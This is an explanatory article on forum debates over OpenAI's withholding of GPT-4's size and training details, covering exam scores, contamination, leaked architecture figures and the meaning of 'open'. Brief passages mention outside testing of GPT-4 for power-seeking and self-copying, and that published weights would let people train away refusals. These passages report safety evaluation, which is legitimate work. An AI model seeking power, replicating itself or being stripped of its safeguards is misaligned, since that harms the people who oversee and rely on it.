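# Hacker News on the secrecy of GPT-4 and the "Sparks of AGI" paper

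## The two documents and the forum

On 14 March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model. Such a model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, draft prose and write code. In the accompanying 98-page technical report (the GPT-4 report), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Eight days later Sébastien Bubeck and 13 co-authors at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (the Sparks paper), arguing that GPT-4 could be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with broad ability at about human level or above, though definitions differ.

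Both documents drew long discussions on Hacker News, a forum for programmers and people who work at startups. Users argued over how informative test scores are when outsiders don't know the model's training data, and over whether OpenAI, given its name, owed anyone an explanation. Some also made predictions, which can be checked against events up to December 2026.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

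GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5, the model then behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It could take images as well as text, but at release paying ChatGPT subscribers could enter only text, and developers had to join a waiting list.

Much of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concerns exams written for people. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers sit, with a score around the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results, including a rating below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, where programmers practise for job interviews, and scored 2 out of 5 on both English exams that American high-school students take for college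 credit.

A shorter part of the report describes how OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's final error in predicting text. They trained much smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results, where C is the amount of computing, L is the model's error, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The forecast was accurate, but the chart that shows this sets GPT-4's own computing at 1 on the horizontal axis, so readers can't learn from it how much computing GPT-4 took.

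OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 made up facts (known as hallucination), made reasoning errors, could process only a limited amount of text at once, and did not learn from experience. Most of the document is a safety appendix, the "system card", which covers risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity and what OpenAI had done about them. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong noted in *gpt 4* that the appendix runs to 60 pages and starts on page 39. The commenter also pointed to a passage on the Alignment Research Center, an outside group to which OpenAI gave early access so that it could test the model for power-seeking behaviour.

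In the report's second section, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the neural-network design common to language models of the time. The company had trained it first on public and licensed data, then adjusted it with human feedback on its answers. OpenAI said it would give no further details about the "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. It cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models as reasons, but argued for neither. It said it planned to show more to third parties who could advise it on weighing those two considerations against the scientific value of openness.

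Three years earlier, OpenAI had disclosed much more. The abstract of its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts in training. The paper also lists the sources of the training text (a filtered crawl of the web, a smaller web collection, two sets of books and English Wikipedia) and the weight of each in the mix. These details weren't enough to rebuild GPT-3, but outsiders could at least ask whether a better result came from a bigger model or a better idea. That question had no public answer for GPT-4.

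### How Hacker News works

Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, launched Hacker News in 2007, and Y Combinator still owns it. Anyone can read it. Registered users can submit links, upvote them and comment on them. They can also reply to each other's comments, forming branching threads. A top-level comment replies to the submission itself rather than to another comment.

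Each upvote adds a point. According to Hacker News's FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of the time since it was posted, so newer links replace older ones unless the older ones keep getting votes. The same formula orders the comments within a thread. User flags, software that demotes overheated arguments, weightings for particular accounts and sites, and moderators' decisions also change the order.

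Users who have earned enough points from others can downvote comments, but not submissions. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes fades to grey and sinks. Users can also flag posts that break the rules. Enough flags kill a post, and moderators check the flags and take flagging privileges away from people who abuse them, according to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*.

Only a comment's author can see how many points it has, which matters a good deal to anyone using these threads as evidence. Graham, posting as pg (2011), explained in *Poll* that the change was meant to prevent exchanges in which people tried to score points off one another. The poll drew 2,376 votes for showing the numbers and 1,772 for hiding them. They were still hidden years later, when minimaxir (2018) wrote in *A List of Hacker News's Undocumented Features and Behaviors* that the purpose was to prevent bandwagoning.

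### The GPT-4 thread

The user e0m submitted OpenAI's announcement on the day of release (*GPT-4*, 2023), and a stored copy of the discussion shows 4,091 points. The moderator Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, apologized, explaining that more than 1,500 comments had come in, the "poor server" was "smoking", and the page now had to show fewer comments at a time. The part of the site that served logged-in users still ran on a single processor core.

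The discussion finished at 2,507 comments, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, an aggregator's tally of posts about the company. Only one OpenAI story of 2023 scored higher, the board's firing of the chief executive Sam Altman that November, with 5,710 points and 2,530 comments. A user in the GPT-4 thread had predicted that it would become the largest discussion in the forum's history, but the November thread had 23 more comments. Despite the GPT-4 thread's size, the site's software probably did not treat it as overheated. By minimaxir's rule of thumb, a discussion counts as overheated once it has more comments than points, and this one had far fewer.

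The stored copy of e0m's thread holds 240 top-level comments, and ten of them quote the sentence about withholding details. Nine people wrote those ten, because cjrd posted the sentence twice, once with "Thanks OpenAI" underneath. Several others added almost nothing to the quotation. cardine followed it with the single word "Open", in quotation marks, option called it a "HUGE step backwards", and optimalsolver asked why anyone would bother to put out a paper at all. Two of the nine, ml_basics and doctoboggan, treated the sentence more as a puzzle than an offence and wondered how large the model was.

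About a dozen further top-level comments ask for the missing facts or object to the secrecy or to the company's name. Four of these are short questions about the number of parameters, including one from germanjoey, who adds "I can't find this anywhere". In total, about 22 of the 240 comments concern secrecy, or about one in eleven. The count is approximate because some comments are hard to classify. For instance, a user called braza regretted that such work was done in private and wished for something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to do it in public, which could be read as a complaint about either the GPT-4 report or the state of universities.

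The complaint was common, but it made up a small part of the discussion. Users shared prices. They could not find GPT-4 in their menus, asked ChatGPT whether it was GPT-4, and were told it was not. One user tried GPT-4 on an altered version of the puzzle about ferrying a goat and a cabbage across a river, and got the answer to the usual version. A doctor close to finishing a radiology fellowship thought colleagues had been in denial about computers reading scans. Several people asked, some more calmly than others, whether they would still have a job.

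In a copy of the Hacker News thread that includes the replies, the first comment, by a user called hooande, argued that the longer context window would have the biggest effect. It did not discuss any of the withheld facts. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. One version of GPT-4 accepted about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which hooande put at 25,000 words. A doctor could paste in a patient's whole history and get a second opinion for very little money.

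The replies underneath turned almost at once to whether a lawyer or doctor may send a client's data to OpenAI, and then to the wish for a model that a business could run on its own machines. One user answered that OpenAI had begun with that sort of openness in mind and had since locked its models down. This is also an argument about closedness, though it grew out of a practical concern, and a count of top-level comments does not include it.

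Users disagreed even about the mood of the thread they were in. lastangryman was "genuinely surprised by the positive reaction" in e0m's thread and expected AI to fill customer service, news and forums with machine-made talk. In the same thread, UniverseHacker saw mostly "denial and goalpost shifting" by people who would not admit how good the model was. A third user, la64710, thought the forum was so much kinder to OpenAI than to Google that somebody might be tampering with it, but gave no evidence. Altman ran Y Combinator until 2019, which makes the suspicion slightly more plausible, but according to the forum's FAQ, its staff are editorially independent and moderate less when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic.

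### What such a thread can show

A thread is good evidence of what someone argued, in their own words, on a given day before anyone knew how things would turn out. That makes it useful for tracing objections and checking predictions, but it is poor evidence of how many people held a view.

Hacker News asks users to vote for stories they find intellectually interesting, so the 4,091 points do not measure approval of GPT-4 or OpenAI. A user who was furious about the GPT-4 report had as much reason to upvote as one who was delighted. Comment scores are hidden, so an outsider cannot tell which comments readers liked. In a stored copy, hooande's comment is in first place, which suggests that it did well with voters, but the ranking does not show how well or whether a moderator influenced it.

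The thread records only people who had something to say and the time to say it, so it leaves out those who read the withholding sentence and didn't mind. The 240 top-level comments are about a tenth of the final total, and some users wrote more than one. Many wrote within hours of the release, before they had used the model or read much of the document; ml_basics admitted to having "just skimmed the paper". Haste does not explain every difference, because two accurate accounts of the report could still differ. The developer Simon Willison, in a same-day note on his own site, recommended it as "98 pages of much more detailed information" and singled out the appendices (Willison (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*). GaggiX, in the thread, had searched the same 98 pages for the architecture and found nothing.

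Counting opinions is harder than counting quotations. For *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025) studied 2,195 Hacker News stories about AI software projects. Two experienced developers, using criteria they had settled beforehand, sorted a sample of 385 comments into positive, negative and neutral. Their agreement was 0.626 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is usually considered substantial, but the two still differed on a fair number of comments. The sampled comments were about ordinary software projects. The GPT-4 thread is probably harder to sort, because it is full of sarcasm and includes a warm review of the new model, with a worry about jobs in the middle, that its poster says at the end was written by ChatGPT.

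## What readers could not check

Readers of a machine-learning paper usually expect to learn enough to repeat the experiment. If repeating it would cost tens of millions of dollars, they can still hope to learn what the researchers changed and how much each change helped. The GPT-4 report allowed neither, so optimalsolver asked what the point of a paper was. In e0m's thread, diimdeep wrote, "Paper or press release ? You decide." fancyredbot found the results very impressive and wanted to know what produced them.

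mk_stjames, who had just finished reading the document, was angrier. Leaving out even the parameter count felt like "a slap in the face to all the academic AI researchers" whose work OpenAI had built on. The debt is real. OpenAI's own reference list credits outsiders with the Transformer, with the MMLU test, and with chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A good deal of this came from Google rather than from universities, but Google had published it.

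Ben Schmidt, who was mapping the text collections behind such models, worried more about how people would use GPT-4 than about repeating the work. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), he argued that anyone deciding where not to use a model needs to know what it was trained on, because training data shapes what the model writes, including any prejudices. OpenAI had used Reddit upvotes to help choose web pages for GPT-2, and it used that collection as a standard for filtering a larger crawl for GPT-3. It disclosed these methods, so outsiders could build imitations of the collection and search them for awful material, but it disclosed no such method for GPT-4.

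### What using the product could settle

In the Hacker News thread, swatcoder compared the missing details about GPT-4 to the staged demonstrations at old technology conferences, and suspected that the model was a superficial update with "flashy patchwork". hnfong disagreed, saying that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from copying its results and that "You can use the product today, right now." dmix distinguished a company guarding the way into a gold mine from one guarding a mine full of fool's gold, and added that anybody could compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

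That is a good answer to swatcoder. A subscriber paying $20 a month could find out in an evening whether GPT-4 was better at their own work, and OpenAI also released Evals, a software framework for testing its models. It is a weaker answer to mk_stjames, because users can't tell from a better output what made it better. whazor made a similar but more practical point, that users could not know how OpenAI had fixed earlier flaws or what drawbacks the fixes had.

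In one of jsheard's experiments, ChatGPT always answered a long sum correctly when asked for the answer directly, but gave a wrong number that changed from run to run when asked to write a speech announcing it. jsheard suspected that OpenAI was sending plain sums to a separate calculator, and for similar reasons doubted that a fix to a widely circulated mistake meant better reasoning. The calculator explanation may well be wrong, since a model can do worse on a sum that is part of another task, but users have no way to find out by prompting ChatGPT.

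Users also could not count on the model staying the same. teruakohatu quoted OpenAI's notice that it would update the long-context model over time and support that day's version until 14 June. If a researcher published a surprising result that summer, others might no longer have had the same model to check it on.

Even invited testers had limited access. The Alignment Research Center tried several early versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI did not give it the final version or let it fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). A commenter on LessWrong's *gpt 4* thought the lack of fine-tuning substantially weakened the Center's test of whether GPT-4 could survive and copy itself, because extra training might have revealed abilities that prompts alone did not.

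### Guesses about the size and design

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so some users tried to estimate it. ivalm used the price. OpenAI was charging $0.12 for a thousand tokens of output, six times what it charged for its main GPT-3 model, and six times 175 billion parameters is roughly one trillion. But $0.12 was the price of the long-context version. The standard version cost $0.06, which by the same reasoning gives about 525 billion. Price was also a poor guide to size, since OpenAI had just begun selling the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the older GPT-3 price.

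doctoboggan expected a model barely larger than GPT-3, or even smaller. The argument came from Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, whose researchers had found that most large models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. For a fixed amount of computing, the best balance was about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Meta's LLaMA models, which did well with far fewer parameters than GPT-3, seemed to confirm it.

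Training a model takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so a well-balanced model of GPT-3's size would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about twelve times what GPT-3 took. doctoboggan was therefore in effect betting that OpenAI had increased its computing by no more than about a factor of twelve, but OpenAI had withheld the amount of computing it used.

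espadrine guessed at the design instead, and proposed a mixture of experts. In such a network, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks (the experts), and the rest stay idle. The model can then hold a great many parameters without using them all for every word. espadrine drew the right consequence, which is that the total would probably be large but would mean less than it had for GPT-3.

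Commenters also disagreed about how GPT-4 processed images. rcme bet that OpenAI used CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system that matches images with text, to write captions for GPT-4. gwern replied that CLIP doesn't write captions, and that its summaries of an image don't preserve how the objects in it relate to each other. According to gwern, OpenAI was "almost certainly" turning each image into a sequence of tokens that the model processed in the same way as words, as several earlier systems did.

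Later in March 2023 the news site Semafor, citing people familiar with the inside story, reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, the same figure as ivalm's. In June the programmer George Hotz said on the podcast *Latent Space* that GPT-4 consisted of eight sets of weights with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a fuller account, which put the total at about 1.8 trillion parameters. It said the model had 16 experts, two of which handled each token, so that each token used about 280 billion parameters. It also said that training had taken about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seventy times as many as GPT-3's.

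If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, espadrine was right about the design and ivalm was right about the order of magnitude, though ivalm's reasoning was shaky. doctoboggan was far off on the total size, but closer on the size of the part of the network used for any one token. gwern seems to have been wrong, since SemiAnalysis described a separate image encoder joined to the language model, which is closer to what espadrine had suggested for images.

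In a July 2023 discussion preserved by hckrnws, a Hacker News mirror, one user asked whether anyone had "anything other than hearsay" about the leaks and answered no. The podcast's host more or less agreed, saying in the same discussion that Hotz was mostly repeating something he had heard. A friend at OpenAI had told the host that the detail did not matter much, which is not a denial. SemiAnalysis named no source. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on the general design and on a total well above Semafor's, but not on the number of experts, and both could have drawn on the same talk among engineers. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, gave 1.8 trillion as the approximate size of OpenAI's best model. Huang was in a position to know, so a mixture of experts of about that size is likely, though the more detailed figures are much less certain.

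### The exam scores

Several users distrusted the exam results in the GPT-4 report. next_xibalba asked whether the model had memorized the exams. amelius pointed out that exams often change little from year to year, so they are a fair test only for a model that has not trained on earlier editions.

OpenAI wrote that it had done no training specifically for the exams, but that the model had seen "a minority of the problems" during ordinary training. For each exam, OpenAI therefore computed a second score without those problems and reported the lower of the two. The commenter cma objected, "A minority can be 49%." Practice exams often reuse old questions that people have discussed at length online, cma added, and readers should treat each statement by a for-profit company as if an adversary had written it.

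An appendix to the GPT-4 report gives the share of each exam's questions that OpenAI found in the training data. OpenAI's staff removed spaces and symbols, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and counted the question as seen if any of the three appeared in the training data. No bar exam questions matched. The share was 39% for the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, 73% for the Advanced Placement exam in US history, and 92% for the one in English literature. cma's figure of 49% was therefore too low for some individual exams.

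Yet the matches don't seem to have helped much. GPT-4 still did poorly in English literature, where nearly everything matched, perhaps because the matching text was a well-known poem or passage rather than a question with its answer. On the LSAT, it did better on the unseen questions than on the whole test. cma's other point, that a search for identical strings will miss a reworded question, is harder to dismiss, and OpenAI acknowledged it. Such a search will also miss the similarity between exams that amelius described. Outsiders could not run a better search because they didn't have the training data.

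Outsiders could still compare GPT-4's performance on old and new problems. Soon after the release, the software engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the gap is hard to explain without memorization.

A more reassuring result came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the 65 questions without images from the 2023 exam, and the model scored 49 marks out of 229. If the questions with images were no harder than the others, that scales to 77 out of 360 on the full exam, which would put GPT-4 somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles of candidates. Memorization can hardly account for the score, because the exam was held on 4 June, almost three months after GPT-4's release.

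The ordinary AI benchmarks also had problems, which OpenAI disclosed in footnotes. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI left out its results. OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, on which GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. GPT-4 was also given chain-of-thought prompting on that test, while the table lists none for GPT-3.5, so the gap reflects at least three causes: the training data, the prompting and the difference between the models themselves.

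The bar exam result attracted the most attention. Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz, who had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), were among the four people who ran the simulated exam for GPT-4. In the earlier paper, they could say little about why GPT-3.5 did badly in some areas of law because they lacked information about its origins and design. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which is a pass in every state that uses the exam. The result's main weakness was that its percentile depends on which human candidates GPT-4 is compared with, a problem unrelated to contamination.

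The "top 10%" figure came from a comparison with people who took the bar exam in Illinois in February. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), following a re-analysis by Eric Martínez, explains that many February candidates failed in July and are retaking the exam, and that they score well below candidates overall. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it scored at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

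*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, objected that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam only once and that no one had replicated the result. This is slightly too strong, since Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of about 76%. The essay scores are more doubtful, because Martínez also criticized how the essays were graded. On the available evidence, GPT-4 did pass, and it did about as well as an average new lawyer. Anyone could have corrected the percentile using public statistics on candidates, regardless of what OpenAI withheld about the model.

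### Disclosure since 2023

On the day of release, cma commented that the sentence about withholding details sounded like "the end of them releasing details on the models". That has largely come true for OpenAI's main products. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, lists broad kinds of training data (public web pages, material from partners, contributions from users and human trainers) and gives no parameter count. It is about as informative on training data and model size as the GPT-4 report was.

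The broadest measure of the industry's openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. In the first edition, in October 2023, OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4, well above the average of 37. The index also gives credit for things like published usage policies, which helped OpenAI despite the secrecy that had annoyed so many readers. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025, partly because of new questions and newly added companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and computing were among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

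OpenAI published a parameter count again in August 2025, for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The larger is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of which are used for each token. Anyone who downloaded the model could count the parameters, but a download doesn't reveal the training text, which OpenAI described only in general terms.

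## The dispute over OpenAI's reasons and its name

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. When ml_basics quoted this explanation in the Hacker News thread, most of the arguments in the replies were hostile to the company. Commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI meant what it wrote about safety, and about the separate question of whether secrecy would make anyone safer.

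### Whether safety was a pretext

Madmallard thought safety had nothing to do with the secrecy. OpenAI wanted power over the market, Madmallard argued, and had added safety as a reason because the public already feared AGI. OrangeMusic made the milder claim that competition, rather than safety, was the real reason.

OrangeMusic's view had good support within a day. Vincent interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* in The Verge. Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He also told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says…* for Fortune, that the secrecy was primarily about competition and that safety would matter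 more as models became more capable. Sutskever had an incentive to sound public-spirited but twice gave the less flattering answer, so it is probably true.

That doesn't establish Madmallard's stronger claim. OpenAI had already cited safety in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model for nine months because it feared misuse. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt then too. Still, OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, and ChatGPT had not yet made the public nervous.

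In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Ben Schmidt doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons, because a company that hides its training data is also harder to sue. Artists were then suing Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the pictures it had trained on. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply. That doesn't prove a legal motive, but legal risk would help explain why OpenAI, which had listed its sources for GPT-3, stopped doing so. If OpenAI hoped to avoid lawsuits, it did not succeed, as the New York Times sued it and Microsoft that December.

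hnfong, replying elsewhere in the thread, needed no hidden motive. OpenAI wanted to keep its lead, and whiplash451 added that tens of billions of dollars were at stake. This plain commercial account fits Sutskever's interviews better than any other. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to act this way as a company, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever granted Vincent that this kind of objection had merit, since more people studying the models would learn more about them, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason.

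### Whether secrecy made anyone safer

detrites turned OpenAI's safety argument around. A small number of people now controlled GPT-4, and somebody with bad intentions could secretly force any of them to hand it over. If everyone got access at the same time, nobody could keep a hidden advantage.

This made no sense to 6gvONxR4sf7o, who asked whether detrites would prefer to give the technology to bad actors right away rather than leave it with people who think a lot about safety and might one day have to give it up. That is a good reply as far as it goes, because a possible leak is better than a certain one. To answer it, detrites would have to show that one secret holder is more dangerous than many open ones. That could be true of software flaws, which defenders with the same model can find and fix first, but it is hard to believe about instructions for making a weapon. Equal access also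 wouldn't give people equal power, because a model of that size needs expensive hardware, and governments and large companies have most of it.

The worry about custody was reasonable, though. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI did not tell the public about the break-in at the time.

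autoexec answered 6gvONxR4sf7o by preferring that everybody have the technology, so that people could decide for themselves what it meant for safety and would not depend on someone else's benevolence. A level playing field wouldn't instantly make everyone safe, autoexec conceded, but an uneven one didn't either. Both statements are true, and they leave the question of which is worse where it was.

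mxkopy went after the assumption that OpenAI's staff were the safe people to leave it with. People who think a lot about safety are themselves the bad actors, mxkopy wrote, if they have other incentives and if nobody knows what safety entails. The point about incentives looks stronger after Sutskever's interviews. The point about ignorance is as much of a problem for autoexec, because if nobody knows what safety requires, millions of people deciding for themselves don't know either.

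In Vincent's article, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good and the worry about centralized power was valid. Whittlestone wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in deciding whether to release such models. Nobody in this exchange proposed that, though it would deal with mxkopy's complaint about incentives without giving the model to everybody.

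eeY3Eech had a different reason for calling secrecy unsafe. If OpenAI would not release its source, competitors would cut their own safety research to get to market sooner, and the world would end up with many unsafe proprietary tools instead of shared safe ones. There was certainly a race. Google and Microsoft were rushing to add AI to their products, and Microsoft had recently laid off a team that checked its AI products against ethical guidelines. But the rush followed the success of ChatGPT, months before the GPT-4 report, so the report's secrecy can't have started it.

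In *OpenAI Announces GPT-4* (2023), a discussion on the technology forum Slashdot, a user who doubted that humanity would survive AI blamed OpenAI for the race. The user complained that OpenAI was slightly ahead and was pushing hardest to turn models into products. If so, publishing GPT-4's recipe could well have made things worse by helping the companies that trailed OpenAI.

detrites, autoexec and 6gvONxR4sf7o were arguing about who should have the technology itself, which the original complainers had not asked for. mk_stjames wanted a parameter count and a vague outline of the design. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware could have trained away GPT-4's refusals, but knowing the parameter count would not have let anyone do anything new. 6gvONxR4sf7o's objection is therefore a strong argument against publishing the weights but a weak one against publishing the facts that most people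 in the thread wanted.

Even publishing GPT-4's weights might have done little harm. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed about as well as GPT-4, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. Sutskever's argument was about later models, which he said would "at some point" make it easy to do a great deal of harm.

### The case for making rivals guess

OpenAI's secrecy got a warmer reception on LessWrong, where many users worry about AI causing a catastrophe. One commenter called it a good thing that reduced risk and might set a norm for other developers, but expected most of the details to leak or be inferred within about three months.

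Another commenter replied that a plausible guess is much less useful to a rival than knowledge. Readers could infer a good deal from the report and its list of who had worked on what. But a developer has to choose the settings for an enormous model by extrapolating from small models. If the extrapolation rule is wrong, the big model falls far short of what it should achieve, and the developer may have spent a billion dollars on it. Published research gave rivals a starting point, but they would have had to reinvent whatever OpenAI had added since. If OpenAI had published its exact formulas, and especially its failures, another competitor might have emerged months or years earlier.

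The best argument for secrecy in any of these discussions is that it slows down rivals. That protects OpenAI's lead, and it also protects the public if the race is dangerous, so the decision to withhold the recipe can't show which of the two OpenAI cared about. The argument is weaker for hiding the parameter count, from which a rival would have learned little about how to carry out the training.

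The forecast of leaks was roughly right, since detailed figures were circulating by July 2023. But OpenAI never confirmed them, so anyone planning to spend a billion dollars still had to guess. A third commenter said that Hacker News of course found the secrecy horrible. Many who mentioned the secrecy did, but most comments in e0m's thread were about something else.

### The meanings of "open"

In that thread, 4gotunameagain wanted to stop the company calling itself OpenAI, and noted that German law forbids misleading company names. Schmidt's Twitter thread, posted the same day, opened by suggesting people could "call it shut" on OpenAI. On Slashdot, Rosco P. Coltrane wished the company would drop the pretence and rename itself. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, collected more comments about the name, including one from Walid Magdy of the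 Alan Turing Institute in London, who didn't mind the secrecy but thought "ClosedAI" would be a more honest name.

Whether the name was misleading depends on what "open" means. It could mean that a company publishes its research, so that others can learn its methods, or the source code used to train and run the model. It could also mean that the company releases the model's weights, which lets others run and alter the model even if they know little about how it was made. GPT-4 was not open in any of these three ways. More loosely, "open" could mean that anyone may use the product, or that everyone shares in the benefits, whoever controls the technology.

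dx034 defended OpenAI on access. At least it had opened up the product to anyone with $20 a month, when companies usually aimed valuable new products of this kind at large business customers. (dx034 added that this was not a defence of OpenAI's actions.) On Slashdot, linuxguy argued that ChatGPT was as available to the masses as a McDonald's burger, and Junta replied, "McDonald's isn't OpenFood either." Junta was right about the word, since almost every shop would be open in linuxguy's sense. dx034's narrower point, about who could buy the product, survives.

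From the start, OpenAI's founders wanted AI's benefits to be shared. In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk an AI project set up so that "the tech belongs to the world". Altman also thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. Entering a race was part of the plan, though eeY3Eech had written that OpenAI's original purpose was to prevent a contest between secretive companies.

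In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI promised more than shared benefits. It set itself the goal of helping humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it would collaborate freely with others and strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. A reader could fairly conclude that "open" covered the research, though OpenAI did not promise to publish everything for ever.

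About three weeks later, Sutskever gave a different account in a private email to Musk and others, writing that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came nearer to its goal. According to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. He also warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

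OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk had accepted the idea of not always sharing the science. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 complaint on Twitter that OpenAI "was created as an open source" company and that this was why he had chosen the name.

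The email also shows that Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open more than three years before Microsoft invested. This weakens a popular story told in different forms by Junta, who thought OpenAI had started open and then discovered that secrecy was more profitable, and Rosco P. Coltrane, who blamed Microsoft's money. The email is also awkward for Sutskever. When Vincent asked him in 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." The email suggests he had never thought OpenAI should go on sharing everything. The people with the best grievance may be researchers who joined in 2016 because of the openness, without knowing that it was partly meant to attract them.

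If "open" means only that the benefits are shared, then OpenAI could withhold GPT-4's parameter count without contradicting its name, and the test is who gets the money and who controls the technology. By March 2023 OpenAI had become a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn. It had also taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and given Microsoft exclusive licences. OpenAI had said it would be free of any need for financial return, so this was a bigger change than anything missing from the GPT-4 report.

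### OpenAI's position since 2023

Sutskever also told Vincent that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he said this in a Reddit question session in January 2025, when someone asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing more of its research. Altman was in favour, but added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

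The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with R1, a strong model that anyone could download. Altman called it very good and said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. Competition now seemed to be a reason for OpenAI to disclose more, though it had been its main reason for secrecy in 2023.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2. The licence allows almost any use, including commercial. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Such testing addresses 6gvONxR4sf7o's worry better than arguing about bad actors in general, although OpenAI was still judging its own model.

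The release included the weights but not the training data, and the models were not OpenAI's best. GPT-5, which followed two days later, was available only as a product. As of December 2026, OpenAI's strongest models are still available only as products.

### Predictions about rivals and open models

On the day of GPT-4's release, chucklenorris found the release boring without the model itself and expected open-source models to slowly outclass OpenAI's, except perhaps on a few specific tasks. But cuuupid, in the same thread, wrote that OpenAI had "successfully privatized AI" and predicted that there would be no open version of GPT-4, and none from another company, for at least a couple of years because OpenAI had trained it on a specialized supercomputer.

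On Hacker News, PoignardAzur thought competitors would catch up "in a matter of years", because they could pay to use OpenAI's models and train their own on the answers. Stanford researchers had just done something similar with Alpaca, a small model tuned on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. dTal objected that competitors already existed. dTal had spent the evening with Anthropic's Claude and found it better than OpenAI's davinci-003, though that model predated GPT-4. karmasimida guessed that catching up would take about a year, and told people to forget about running such a model on their own machines.

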